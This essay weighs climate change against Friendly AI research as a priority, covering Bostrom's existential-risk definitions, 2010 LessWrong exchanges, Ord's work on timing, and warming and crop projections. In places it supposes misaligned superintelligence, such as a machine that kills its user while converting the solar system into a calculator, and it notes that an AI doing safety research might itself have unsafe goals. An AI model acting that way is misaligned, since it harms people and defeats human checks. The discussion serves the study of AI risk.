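# Climate change or AI risk first? The dispute over near-term catastrophes and Friendly AI

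## Friendly AI, existential risk and the two opposing arguments

Since the early 2000s, people who worry about the survival of humanity have disagreed about which danger to work on first. Some start with near-term threats, above all climate change. They fear a social collapse, meaning a large and lasting loss of the institutions, trade and industry that advanced research depends on, and they point out that it would also end the research that might make very capable machines safe. Others start with AI. They say humanity might get through a warming climate or a nuclear standoff by luck, but a superintelligence (a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) will not just happen to have goals that people can live with.

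### The people and institutions

The argument began among transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan. Beard and Torres (2024), in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk, trace the community to the late 1980s and 1990s, when the internet brought its members together. One branch, the Singularitarians, expects superintelligence to transform the world and wants to help make the result good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Singularitarian, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Beard and Torres date the founding to 2005, but the institute was already publishing in June 2001.

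Yudkowsky also started LessWrong, a community blog about human rationality, where commenters debated the two positions in 2010. The question of priorities came up again in 2011, when the mathematician John Baez interviewed Yudkowsky. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript from the large grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky bluntly explained the institute's purpose. He said that civilisation was not handling the friendliness of AI on its own and that he did not expect this to change, so MIRI would do it by finding people who could map the theoretical problems and the money to pay them.

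The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford in 2005. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an independent research group, followed in 2011, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge in 2012. Much of the later money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how a given sum or career can do the most good. Beard and Torres also describe a more recent group, rooted in environmental science, disaster studies and public policy, that studies how failures spread through connected systems and has revived interest in climate change as a possible cause of catastrophe. Many people have moved between these groups, so the sides in the dispute don't correspond exactly to particular institutions.

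### What Friendly AI means

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligent machine built with goals that reliably serve human values. Most researchers now say "aligned AI". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI more broadly, as the production of actions that benefit people without harming them, by any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

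The definition also covers machines far past that point, which restricts what designers may do. They may not rely on the machine being unintelligent or believing something false, since such a fix works only until the machine improves. They should also assume that nobody can restrain it by force. "Friendly" describes outward behaviour, so the machine need not have anything like a human instinct for friendship. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction for general readers, defines Friendly AI more simply as AI whose actions are, on the whole, "beneficial to humans and humanity".

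A machine could fail this test without malice. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) imagined a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom's paper is also the source of the standard definition of existential risk. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes any global catastrophe from which humanity could recover, however many people it kills. Bostrom called these lesser risks endurable, though not necessarily acceptable, and included moderate global warming, deep recessions and a conventional world war among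 them.

Two of his categories matter for the dispute. In a "bang", intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden disaster. In a "crunch", people live on but can never develop further. The other two, "shrieks" and "whimpers", cover futures in which a highly advanced civilisation arises but most of what it could have achieved never happens. He lists eleven bangs, roughly from most to least probable. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, and runaway warming, in which the heating feeds on itself until Earth resembles Venus, is last.

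A permanent collapse, or "crunch", is an existential disaster under Bostrom's 2002 definition even if millions of people remain alive. He did not take recovery from a collapse for granted, because earlier generations would already have used the most accessible coal, oil and minerals, though good records of past technology would help the survivors. He thought crunches much less likely than bangs, and advised readers not to let them dominate their thinking unless technological and economic development slowed down a lot.

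Whether a catastrophe counts as existential depends on the word "permanently" and on what one counts as potential. A collapse that takes three centuries to repair is a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if it were never repaired. Bostrom measured potential against "posthumanity", a society of beings with vastly greater minds and longer lives, and as Beard and Torres observe, most people do not share that aim. Someone who doesn't may see a stable, low-technology world as sad or even tolerable, while a transhumanist sees something close to extinction.

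Bostrom proposed that anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He called this rule of thumb Maxipok. Both sides can accept it, but they disagree about which work raises that probability most.

### The foreclosure argument

The foreclosure argument for starting with near-term threats is that a collapse would prevent all further work on Friendly AI. It has four premises.

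1. A catastrophe, from climate change or another near-term threat, may come before anyone builds superintelligence.
2. The catastrophe would destroy the capacity for advanced research.
3. Nobody can build safe AI without that capacity.
4. Extra effort now can prevent the catastrophe, or at least make it less likely.

Therefore, people who want safe AI should work on the near-term threat first.

Few people would deny that developing safe AI takes chips, electricity and trained people. It is much more doubtful that climate change would do enough damage to stop the research. Warming could kill a great many people and still leave several countries with working universities and chip factories, in which case research would continue.

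The argument is also odd because a collapse that stops work on safe AI would stop work on unsafe AI as well. The survivors would be in no danger from superintelligence as long as they could not build one, but they would lose the good future that safe AI would have brought. The premises are not very persuasive unless a person values that future and thinks AI is the way to reach it.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that preventing a collapse has some value for someone who cares about Friendly AI, not that it should come first. For it to come first, an hour or a dollar spent on preventing collapse must do more good than the same hour or dollar spent on Friendly AI, and none of the premises is about that comparison.

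### The unavoidable-risk argument

The case for starting with the machines is the unavoidable-risk argument, and it runs as follows.

1. A technological civilisation that survives its other dangers will sooner or later build superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence without Friendly goals would probably be an existential disaster.
3. Friendly goals will not turn up by luck, or as a by-product of making machines more capable. Somebody has to solve a separate set of problems.
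4. Humanity may escape its other dangers by luck, even if nobody works on them.
5. Extra effort now makes it likelier that the solution is ready in time.

Therefore, people who care about human survival should work on Friendly AI first.

Bostrom wrote that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", and that a watertight ban on a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible. He saw this as a reason to want superintelligence early, since it could help against the other risks. Yudkowsky reasoned similarly about nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He argued that safe AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than safe nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI, which made Friendly AI "the best challenge to confront first". This reasoning applies only partly to climate change. A safe superintelligence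 might well help with the climate, but a stable climate also helps AI research by keeping the researchers' civilisation running.

Yudkowsky argued that growing computing power reduces the ingenuity needed to build an AI, but leaves the ingenuity needed to make it Friendly about the same. If so, dangerous AI becomes easier to build over time, and better machines would not automatically have Friendly goals. The LessWrong wiki entry *friendly artificial intelligence* uses the term "open problems in Friendly AI" for problems that people must solve to build a Friendly AI but plausibly need not solve to build a superintelligence with arbitrary values. The argument depends on these problems being hard, but naming them does not establish how many there are or how hard they are.

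Some of the sharpest doubts came from inside the community. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had endorsed *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001 as the most intelligent writing on AI he had read in years. In 2010 he published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel 2010). He understood the institute to be arguing that an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design will probably reach superhuman ability very fast, and will then probably be one of the great majority of possible minds that fit human values too poorly to keep people around. He thought the argument made sense if one accepted its premises, but he did not accept them. If Goertzel is right, every surviving civilisation still has to go through the creation of superintelligence, but doing so unprepared is much less likely to be fatal than the institute believed.

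This argument has the same gap as the opposing one. A danger that everyone must face eventually is not necessarily the one they should face first. A crew that must sail through a dangerous strait will still stop to plug a bad enough leak.

### A two-factor model

A small model puts both arguments on one scale. Let *q* be the chance that a catastrophe ends research for good before superintelligence arrives. Let *s* be the chance that AI turns out safe, given that research survives. Then:

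chance of a good outcome = (1 − *q*) × *s*

If, for illustration, *q* = 2% and *s* = 50%, the chance of a good outcome is 0.98 × 0.50, or 49%. Cutting *q* by one percentage point gives 0.99 × 0.50 = 49.5%, a gain of 0.5 points. Raising *s* by one percentage point gives 0.98 × 0.51 = 49.98%, a gain of 0.98 points, nearly twice as much. Even eliminating the risk of catastrophe would give only 1.00 × 0.50 = 50%, a gain of one point.

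Making AI safer helps whenever research survives, which is nearly always, while preventing a collapse helps only if AI would then have turned out safe, which happens half the time in this example. In general, raising *s* by a percentage point does more good than lowering *q* by a point as long as *q* and *s* add up to less than 100%.

| *q* | *s* | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from one point off *q* | Gain from one point on *s* |
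|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 49.0% | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 50% | 40.0% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 2% | 90% | 88.2% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 90% | 72.0% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Near-term threats take priority only in the bottom row, where collapse is fairly likely and AI will probably be safe anyway. The dispute is largely about the assumptions needed to set priorities from this table: that a collapse allows no recovery, that changing *q* does not affect *s*, and that changing either by one point takes the same resources.

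The benefit of preventing a collapse also depends on whether survivors would rebuild. If the chance of a collapse is 10% and survivors would rebuild in four cases out of five, *q* is again 2%, but cutting the chance of collapse by one point now lowers *q* by only 0.2 points and adds only 0.1 points to the chance of a good outcome. The length of the wait for superintelligence matters too. At a steady risk of one in a thousand per year, *q* is about 2% over twenty years and 9.5% over a century, so the foreclosure argument weakens as superintelligence gets closer.

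Lowering *q* could either raise or lower *s*. Work against climate change might leave governments less desperate, and so make AI developers more careful. If each one-point drop in *q* also raised *s* by about half a point, the two kinds of work would tie at the starting numbers. But a richer, more stable world might build superintelligence sooner, with less time for safety research. At the starting numbers, near-term work is the better choice if lowering *q* by a point costs less than about half as much as raising *s* by a point, but nobody knows either cost with any precision.

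The formula also has room for just two outcomes, good and not good. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) attacks that picture directly. Its authors write the value of an action, compared with doing nothing useful, as

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b) × *K*_b + *P*ₓ × (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

where *P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and the subscripts mark the action (x) and the baseline (b). In their example a world government would remove a 1% risk of extinction but make the future 5% less valuable for all time. The gain is 1% of *K*_b, the loss is 5%, and Maxipok recommends the world government anyway.

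Climate change could do this in-between kind of harm. In a hotter, poorer and more authoritarian world, researchers might still have laboratories and build safe AI, but bad institutions would control it. That outcome would count as a complete success under the two-factor model. Someone who expects futures like that has a reason to work on climate change even if there is no collapse.

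## Why Friendly AI was said to need a research field early

The unavoidable-risk argument depends on its fifth premise, that extra effort now makes it more likely that the solution will be ready in time. In 2010 that premise was hard to defend, because superintelligence seemed distant even to many people who worried about it, and nobody knew what the machines would look like. Even if every surviving civilisation must one day make such a machine safe, it could leave that work to the generation about to build one and focus on the climate until then. Supporters of an early start answered that the research would take too long to be left that late, and that almost nobody had begun it.

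### The exchange of June 2010

Vladimir Nesov, a frequent LessWrong commenter, argued for starting Friendly AI research early in *Open Thread June 2010, Part 3* (2010). He was replying to multifoliaterose, a newcomer who found it unsettling how sure many members were that the Singularity Institute's work mattered more than anything else. Nesov thought superintelligence was certain to come if civilisation lasted, though he did not think it was imminent. The result would then depend entirely on the values of the agents driving it. He concluded that people needed a good theory of preference, an account of what humans want that is exact enough for a machine to act on. He wrote that this problem in mathematics and philosophy "could easily take at least 100 years".

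Nesov offered no calculation for his estimate of a hundred years and said only that the problem sounded like one of that size. If the work does take a hundred years and superintelligence is 110 years away, researchers have to start within ten years to finish in time. If they start in year twenty, they will finish ten years late, though for most of a century nothing will seem to have gone wrong. If superintelligence is only thirty years away, even work started today will finish seventy years late. A very high estimate of the difficulty therefore supports an early start only if superintelligence is also very far off. Otherwise it supports slowing the development of superintelligence, or hoping that a partial solution is good enough.

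multifoliaterose doubted that the choice was so stark. If the builders took some care, they would more likely end up with an AI that shared part of human values than with one that turned everything into paperclips, the community's stock example of a worthless goal. Nesov replied that human values are too complicated to get into a machine by accident, and that even a small mismatch might lose most of the value of the future. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, said this depended on how one values resources. Is getting all of the reachable universe really a hundred times better than getting one per cent of it? Someone who answers no can see a partly Friendly machine as a fairly good result, and has less to fear from a hurried solution by a later generation.

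multifoliaterose was not convinced that AI was a greater risk than world war or a shortage of natural resources. Nesov wasn't either, if "greater" meant more likely to end humanity's future. He claimed only that unfriendly AI was the one danger people would have to deal with if they survived the others: "On other problems we can luck out, not on this one." Unless somebody solved it, work on the other risks would be "for naught", relatively speaking. multifoliaterose replied that all the work on Friendly AI would also be for naught if another catastrophe came first, and Nesov agreed.

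Nesov could agree without weakening his case. In the two-factor model, the chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving other catastrophes multiplied by the chance of solving the AI problem. If either is zero, work on the other is for naught, but that doesn't settle which to work on. Nesov argued for AI because of what happens when each problem is neglected. Civilisation may well survive a neglected nuclear or climate risk, but he thought a neglected AI problem would be fatal. multifoliaterose was willing to say that humanity should put all its resources into Friendly AI if superhuman AI was going to arrive before every other existential threat. Nesov wanted only for Friendly AI to get more than almost none.

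multifoliaterose had imagined society losing a source of electricity before finding a substitute, and permanently returning to preindustrial life. One commenter in the thread objected that scarcity raises prices and people switch to something else. Another, khafra, answered that energy is a special case because producing it uses energy, and a society may not have enough left to both feed itself and rebuild its power supply. If that happened before anyone built superintelligence, it might delay the work so long that another disaster would come first. On this view, the threat of collapse is a reason to hurry towards AI. khafra expected a gap in the energy supply between 2015 and 2060, but as of 2026 AI research has not run out of electricity.

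### The world government objection

Shulman objected instead to the word "unavoidable". He wrote that a stable and benevolent world government could take its time over AI, or approach it gradually by improving human intelligence through biology and culture, and that people in 2010 should count such a government as almost a complete victory over existential risk. Nobody in that world would have to solve Friendly AI early, because nobody could build unsafe AI in the meantime.

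Nesov thought that only an unrealistic world dictatorship could stop technological progress everywhere, and that somebody would still have to solve Friendly AI eventually. Shulman argued that Nesov's own timescale of a hundred years left time for reliable lie detectors, the spread of democracy, more unions of states like the European Union, and whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). The value of one more person working on Friendly AI theory therefore had to be weighed against that of one more person working on the institutions that would govern these developments.

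Nesov accepted the comparison and argued that theory was the better focus for the time being. He thought brain emulation was decades away, perhaps more than a century. It depended on worldwide technical efforts that a few people could hardly influence, and in 2010 few would listen to proposals for governing it. Ordinary humans could, however, work out a theory of Friendliness. He added that, whether or not the theory was finished, a respectable technical programme might win academic recognition for the danger, which might help bring about the institutional changes Shulman wanted. He was not confident of this, because experts might recognise the problem while the rest of the world stayed indifferent.

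### Five reasons for putting AI first

In August 2010 multifoliaterose developed these doubts in a post, *Other Existential Risks*. The post interprets the Singularity Institute as claiming that promoting Friendly AI and opposing unsafe AI were the best ways for an organisation with its resources to prevent existential catastrophe. multifoliaterose insisted that any argument for this claim must quantitatively compare the effects of working on AI with those of working on other existential risks. The Institute had published no such comparison. Its supporters had five arguments, which the post labels A to E.

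The first claim was that superhuman AI would probably arrive soon. Yudkowsky had said "one to ten decades and probably on the lower side of that". multifoliaterose conceded that AI should come first if Yudkowsky was right, but found no detailed case for such early dates. Shulman replied with some reasons to think there was a substantial chance of superhuman AI this century. The time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI. Computing hardware was improving predictably, which would make experiments cheap and attract companies and researchers to the field, even if slow theoretical work still limited progress. Brain imaging was also improving. The hardware argument has held up best, since today's leading systems depend on enormous amounts of computing and owe little to brain scans.

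Yudkowsky now looks much closer to the truth about dates than his critic expected. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord puts his median at 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% range runs from three years to a hundred, but the median is only 28 years after the post. But multifoliaterose's concession was too generous, because an early date makes AI more urgent but doesn't mean that anyone can do much about it.

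According to claim B, a Friendly AI would reduce every other risk. multifoliaterose accepted this as a reason to favour AI if all else was equal. But human-level AI might be so far off that people would have to survive the other dangers without its help. Claim C, from Nesov, was that humanity must build Friendly AI sooner or later and might as well start now. multifoliaterose saw "something to this idea" but thought that the lost chances to prevent nearer catastrophes outweighed the benefit. The post gives no figures for that judgement, which is the same fault that multifoliaterose found in the Institute.

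Claim D was that dangers from advanced technology received less than their share of attention, so an extra person could do more there. multifoliaterose replied that all existential risks got very little attention, and that people may neglect a problem because they know they can't do anything about it. Shulman made one of the better points in the dispute when he answered that most existential risks get attention because of smaller harms that people already fear. Governments prepare for ordinary epidemics, which gives some protection against a disease that could kill everyone. Climate policy is also motivated mostly by damage well short of extinction. AI had hardly any support of this kind in 2010, apart from some early interest in "machine ethics" prompted by military drones, so Friendly AI research, unlike climate policy, would not have gone ahead without transhumanists.

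The last argument, claim E, was that nuclear war and resource shortages were unlikely to kill everyone and so did not count as existential risks. multifoliaterose replied that any event that permanently kept humanity from a "transhuman paradise" would count. That is correct under Bostrom's definition, but again it doesn't show how likely a permanent loss is. A commenter under the post calculated how much a temporary loss would matter, using Bostrom's estimate that cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that estimate, a disaster that delays humanity by 10,000 years is as bad as a thousandth of a percentage point of existential risk. Cutting the chance of that disaster by ten percentage points is therefore worth as much as cutting existential risk by one ten-thousandth of a point. If survivors recover, and if one accepts Bostrom's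 way of valuing the far future, preventing the disaster does almost nothing for the long term.

multifoliaterose ended by recommending more research into all existential risks, since nobody knew enough to rank them. The Institute could credibly hold that AI came first but could not credibly be confident about it. A note added in February 2014 says that the Institute, by then called MIRI, had "evolved substantially" and that the criticisms no longer applied to it. The note withdraws a complaint against one organisation. It does not supply the missing comparison or say that AI would win it.

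### When early work is worth more

Everyone in these exchanges was guessing how much an hour of work in 2010 was worth compared with an hour in 2030 or 2050. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) sets out the factors that this depends on.

Ord began with a reason to wait. People see distant threats poorly, a problem he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may later find that another risk or another part of the AI problem mattered more, or that regulation was the better approach. Mainstream researchers might have done the same work anyway, or later tools might have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

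Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Setting a movement's direction is one example, because a movement that is training the wrong specialists loses less if it finds out in its second year than in its twentieth. Skills and well-run organisations are also useful for longer if people build them early. In Ord's account, growth has the largest effect. Recruits bring in further recruits, so an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Growth slows once the people who are easiest to interest have joined, and a movement that expands too fast may lose its values or fall apart.

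Nesov's argument depends most on Ord's last consideration, which Ord called serial depth. Some research has to be done in sequence, just as each storey of a skyscraper has to be built before the next, so adding people late helps less than starting early. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay. The business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most, while Nesov had been talking about a century. Research in mathematics and philosophy may well require longer sequences of steps than a business project, but nobody in the exchange showed that Friendly AI required a sequence that would take a hundred years.

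Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median for a subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050. Because this seemed to leave 25 to 35 years, he advised people to spend the next decade mainly on course-setting, self-improvement and growth, and to leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for research that serves those three purposes. A little early work can show whether a risk is real. It can also make the subject respectable enough to attract mainstream academics, which was Nesov's secondary argument in 2010.

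Luke Muehlhauser had already put the choice more concretely in *So You Want to Save the World*, his early list of open problems in Friendly AI. He asked whether, over ten years, people would get further by doing research throughout, or by spending seven years on funding and on improving people's reasoning, and then hiring more and better researchers for the last three. He left the question open. Ten researchers working for ten years put in 100 researcher-years. Matching that in three years takes about 33 researchers, so the group must grow by about 19% a year during the seven years of preparation. Ord thought that double-digit growth was possible in a young movement, so waiting could easily yield more researcher-years. But if the research includes more than three years of steps that must be done in sequence, the group can't finish on time however many researchers it hires.

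### Two ways to build a field

In 2011 a LessWrong commenter compared two ways of reducing the danger from AI, and attached numbers to them. Let *P* be the probability that AI causes an existential disaster. The Singularity Institute was trying to develop Friendly AI largely outside the mainstream. The commenter gave this a 0.1% chance of success, and guessed that success would cut the risk to a tenth of *P*. The alternative was to support respected AI researchers who cared about safety and could change the habits of the whole field. That had a 30% chance of working, but would cut the risk only to nine-tenths of *P*. The expected risk in each case is:

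Institute's own research: 0.999 × *P* + 0.001 × 0.1*P* = 0.9991*P*

Work within the AI community: 0.70 × *P* + 0.30 × 0.9*P* = 0.97*P*

If *P* is 50%, the Institute's research lowers it by 0.045 percentage points and work within the AI community lowers it by 1.5 points, about 33 times as much. The Institute would need a 3.3% chance of success to match that, so someone who put its chance at 5% would reverse the ranking. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody had a good way to estimate. The commenter admitted to judging the Institute only from outside, and worried that planning to become one of those respected researchers made the conclusion a little self-serving.

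The two approaches can also help each other. If early technical work made safety look like a serious subject, it might raise the chance of changing the field from 30% to 31%. That extra point would be worth 0.01 × 0.1*P*, or 0.001*P*, slightly more than the 0.0009*P* that the Institute's research was worth directly. With odds like these, the best reason to do early research is the one Ord gave, that it may bring in other people.

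Another participant in the discussion guessed that nuclear war lowers the chance of a good outcome from AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage points. By that estimate, if *P* is 50%, ending the whole danger of nuclear war would do more good than the Institute's own research but less than winning over the AI community. Nobody can end the whole danger, and the comparison rests on two people's guesses. But it is roughly the comparison multifoliaterose had asked for, and the result depends on which kind of AI work is considered.

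### What became of the field

The field did grow. Ord recalls in *Broad Timelines* that when he met Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the subject Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments compete for them. Universities such as MIT and Berkeley have set up centres for AI safety. The early organisers deserve some of the credit, though it's hard to say how much, because AI also became far more impressive over the same years. In five years, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus cut their average estimate of the time left until human-level AI from about fifty years to about five. News like that would have drawn people into safety research even without the early organisers' work, but they would probably have found fewer teachers and a less developed set of problems.

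The early technical work has lasted less well. Muehlhauser listed problems such as how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting its own decision procedure, or while its whole picture of the world changed, and how to derive a utility function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, from inconsistent human desires. Several of the problems concerned transparent machines with explicit goals. The leading systems today are neural networks trained on data, and nobody writes their goals down as a formula. Muehlhauser's post now opens with a warning that it is "very out-of-date". Neither large language models nor the transformer design behind them existed nine years before Ord wrote *Broad Timelines*, so no one in 2010 could have studied them. This is what Ord meant by nearsightedness, although a defender of the list could answer that a machine of any design still has to keep its goals as it improves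 itself.

At the end of 2020, MIRI's leaders reported that the main research effort they had begun in 2017 had largely failed. In January 2024 they announced that they would put policy and public communication first, and would seek an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. They thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time without such an agreement. Nesov's hundred-year figure supports the same conclusion once superintelligence is a decade or two away, because it is then too late to start early and only a delay can help. MIRI also ended up close to Shulman's side of the 2010 exchange. A halt enforced by governments is very different from a benevolent world government, but both are meant to let people solve the problem without a race.

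MIRI may have failed because the problem needed as much time as Nesov feared and the work began too late. Or perhaps researchers could do little before the machines existed, in which case starting in 1990 would not have helped either. The fate of the early problem list only slightly favours the second explanation, because one small organisation's failure is weak evidence about what a large field could have done.

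Better tools could change the value of early work again. Ord had warned that early researchers might spend time on work that later tools would make easy, and Muehlhauser had asked whether people could get an AI to do the philosophy of Friendly AI before the AI became dangerous. If they can, machines may do in a few years much of what Nesov expected to take people a century, and the amount of work humans did in the 2010s will matter little.

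Leaving this research to machines would work only if they did it properly. The research is supposed to establish whether a machine's goals are safe, so nobody can assume that the machine doing it already has safe goals. People would have to check its results.

Those people need years of training in a field that already exists, which is a better argument for having started early than the hundred years of mathematics was.

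## How climate change and other near-term threats could lead to social collapse

People can check an AI's safety research only in a society that still has universities, a power supply and chip factories. The foreclosure argument begins with the claim that a catastrophe, usually climate change, may come before anyone builds superintelligence. Hardly anyone would deny that this is possible, but it matters for setting priorities only if such a catastrophe is reasonably likely, could come soon enough, and would do enough damage to stop research.

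### How much warming, and by when

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares governments' climate pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris Agreement. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) reported that UNEP's October 2026 assessment projected warming of 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels by 2100 under current policies, or 2.6°C if countries kept their latest pledges in full. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group, put current policies at 2.7°C in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), with a range from 2.2°C to 3.4°C. According to Argus Media, a different UNEP report from September 2026 gave 2.6°C for current policies and put warming so far at about 1.4°C. These central estimates differ by much less than the uncertainty in any one of them.

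In its last full assessment, completed in 2023, the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected somewhat more warming, 3.2°C, under the policies in place at the end of 2020. Researchers are now replacing that assessment's emissions scenarios, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

The outlook was worse when LessWrong argued about priorities in 2010. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected warming of up to 6.4°C. The International Energy Agency's *New energy realities* (2008) warned that current trends could eventually warm the world by up to 6°C. In November 2010, *The Emissions Gap Report*, by den Elzen, Hare and colleagues, assessed for UNEP the pledges countries had made after the Copenhagen climate summit. According to the Swiss Academy of Sciences' (SCNAT) page on the report, the emission levels implied by those pledges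 would likely lead to 2.5°C to 5°C of warming by 2100.

| Projection | Assumption | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2007 | No climate policy, six scenarios | 1.1–6.4°C by the 2090s, above the 1980–1999 average |
| IEA, 2008 | No new policies | Up to 6°C, eventually |
| UNEP, 2010 | Copenhagen pledges | 2.5–5°C by 2100 |
| IPCC, 2023 | Policies in place at the end of 2020 | 3.2°C by 2100 |
| UNEP, 2026 | Current policies | 2.8°C by 2100 |
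| UNEP, 2026 | Latest pledges kept in full | 2.6°C by 2100 |
| Climate Action Tracker, 2026 | Current policies | 2.7°C (2.2–3.4°C) by 2100 |

The fairest comparison is between the two UNEP estimates based on pledges, which moved from 2.5–5°C to 2.6°C in sixteen years. Most of the improvement is in the projected path of emissions, because current emissions are still very high. Den Elzen and colleagues expected 56 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2020 if nobody acted, and Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025. But emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% since, and solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts.

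The improvement has also stalled. UNEP's estimate of warming under current policies fell from 3.1°C in 2024 to 2.8°C in 2025, but part of that drop came from a change of method, according to the summary in the University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). Climate Action Tracker's estimate has risen slightly, from 2.6°C to 2.7°C.

The foreclosure argument depends on what happens before superintelligence arrives, so a projection for 2100 may be the wrong one to use. Climate Action Tracker expects long-term warming to pass 1.5°C around 2030. At the recent rate of about a quarter of a degree per decade, it would reach roughly 1.7°C by 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI. If that date is right, a collapse that came first would have to happen in a world only about 0.3°C warmer than today's. Emissions cuts could do little to prevent it, because the IPCC's 2021 assessment puts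 average warming over 2021–2040 at 1.5°C in its lowest-emissions scenario and 1.6°C in its highest. Food reserves or better diplomacy could do more in twelve years. But someone who expects AI to arrive much later still has reason to care about a world with 2.8°C of warming.

### From heat to failed states

Warming could cause social collapse only through a chain of events, and the evidence gets weaker with each step. Climate Action Tracker reports more than 50,000 deaths in Europe in the summer of 2026, and statisticians can estimate such tolls fairly well by comparing total deaths with those in a normal year. Deaths on that scale are a disaster, but they do not force laboratories to close.

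Crops matter more. In *Anthropogenic Climate Change Has Slowed Global Agricultural Productivity Growth*, Ortiz-Bobea and colleagues (2021) used a model of a world without warming to estimate that warming since 1961 had left farm productivity about 21% lower than it would otherwise have been. Over the same period, the world's measured cereal harvest more than tripled, because the gains from better seeds, fertiliser and irrigation far exceeded the losses from warming.

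Hultgren and colleagues (2025) modelled future harvests of six staple crops in *Impacts of Climate Change on Global Agriculture Accounting for Adaptation*, allowing for the ways farmers adjust. They estimated that each extra degree of warming would cut production by about 120 kilocalories per person per day, or 4.4% of recommended consumption. Going from 1.4°C to 2.8°C would cut it by about 170 kilocalories, or roughly 6%. Many poor people could not afford the higher food prices, but the world would still be able to produce enough food for everyone.

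Average harvests don't show the bad years that could start a crisis. *Future Warming Increases Probability of Globally Synchronized Maize Production Shocks* (Tigchelaar et al., 2018) estimates the chance that the four countries that export most of the world's maize will each lose more than a tenth of their crop in the same year. That chance is close to zero today, but rises to 7% with 2°C of warming and 86% with 4°C. The fall in projected warming since 2010 has therefore removed a lot of this danger, though by no means all.

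Supporters of a low estimate of the risk have sometimes been careless about crops. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill guessed that farming would remain possible even with fifteen degrees of warming, since the heat would not pass lethal limits for crops in most regions. A reader commenting on Torres (2022), *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, objected that heat kills crops such as rice at around 45–47°C, but 30–34°C during flowering is enough to destroy nearly the whole yield. Farmers can change varieties and planting dates, and nobody expects fifteen degrees this century, but plant survival is still the wrong test because plants can survive without producing food.

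The next step is migration and economic loss. The World Bank's *Groundswell* (2021) estimates that up to 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050. About 7.4 million people moved between American states in 2019, and at that rate there would be more than 200 million moves over 28 years. Most of those Americans chose to move and had somewhere to go, which may not be true of a farmer who leaves a flooded district in Pakistan. The number of people who move is therefore not enough to predict how much instability will follow.

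Economists disagree widely about the economic losses from warming. William Nordhaus's standard model puts the damage from 3°C at about 2% of world income. *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) estimated a 19% loss by mid-century, compared with a world without further warming. *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025, after critics traced part of the result to faulty data from Uzbekistan. Kotz's team put the corrected loss at 17%. If income per person grows by 2% a year, a 17% loss amounts to about nine years of growth, and people in 2050 would on average still be richer than today, though some countries would do far worse than the average.

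The best evidence on climate and conflict is a structured survey of eleven experts who had disagreed in print, *Climate as a Risk Factor for Armed Conflict* (Mach et al., 2019). The experts thought that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of the risk of armed conflict within countries over the past century, and that poverty, weak states and recent violence mattered more. They put the chance that climate would substantially increase that risk at 13% with 2°C of warming and 26% with 4°C. Researchers disagree even about the well-studied Syrian civil war. Some blame it partly on the drought that preceded it, but *Climate Change and the Syrian Civil War Revisited* (Selby et al., 2017) found little good evidence for the link.

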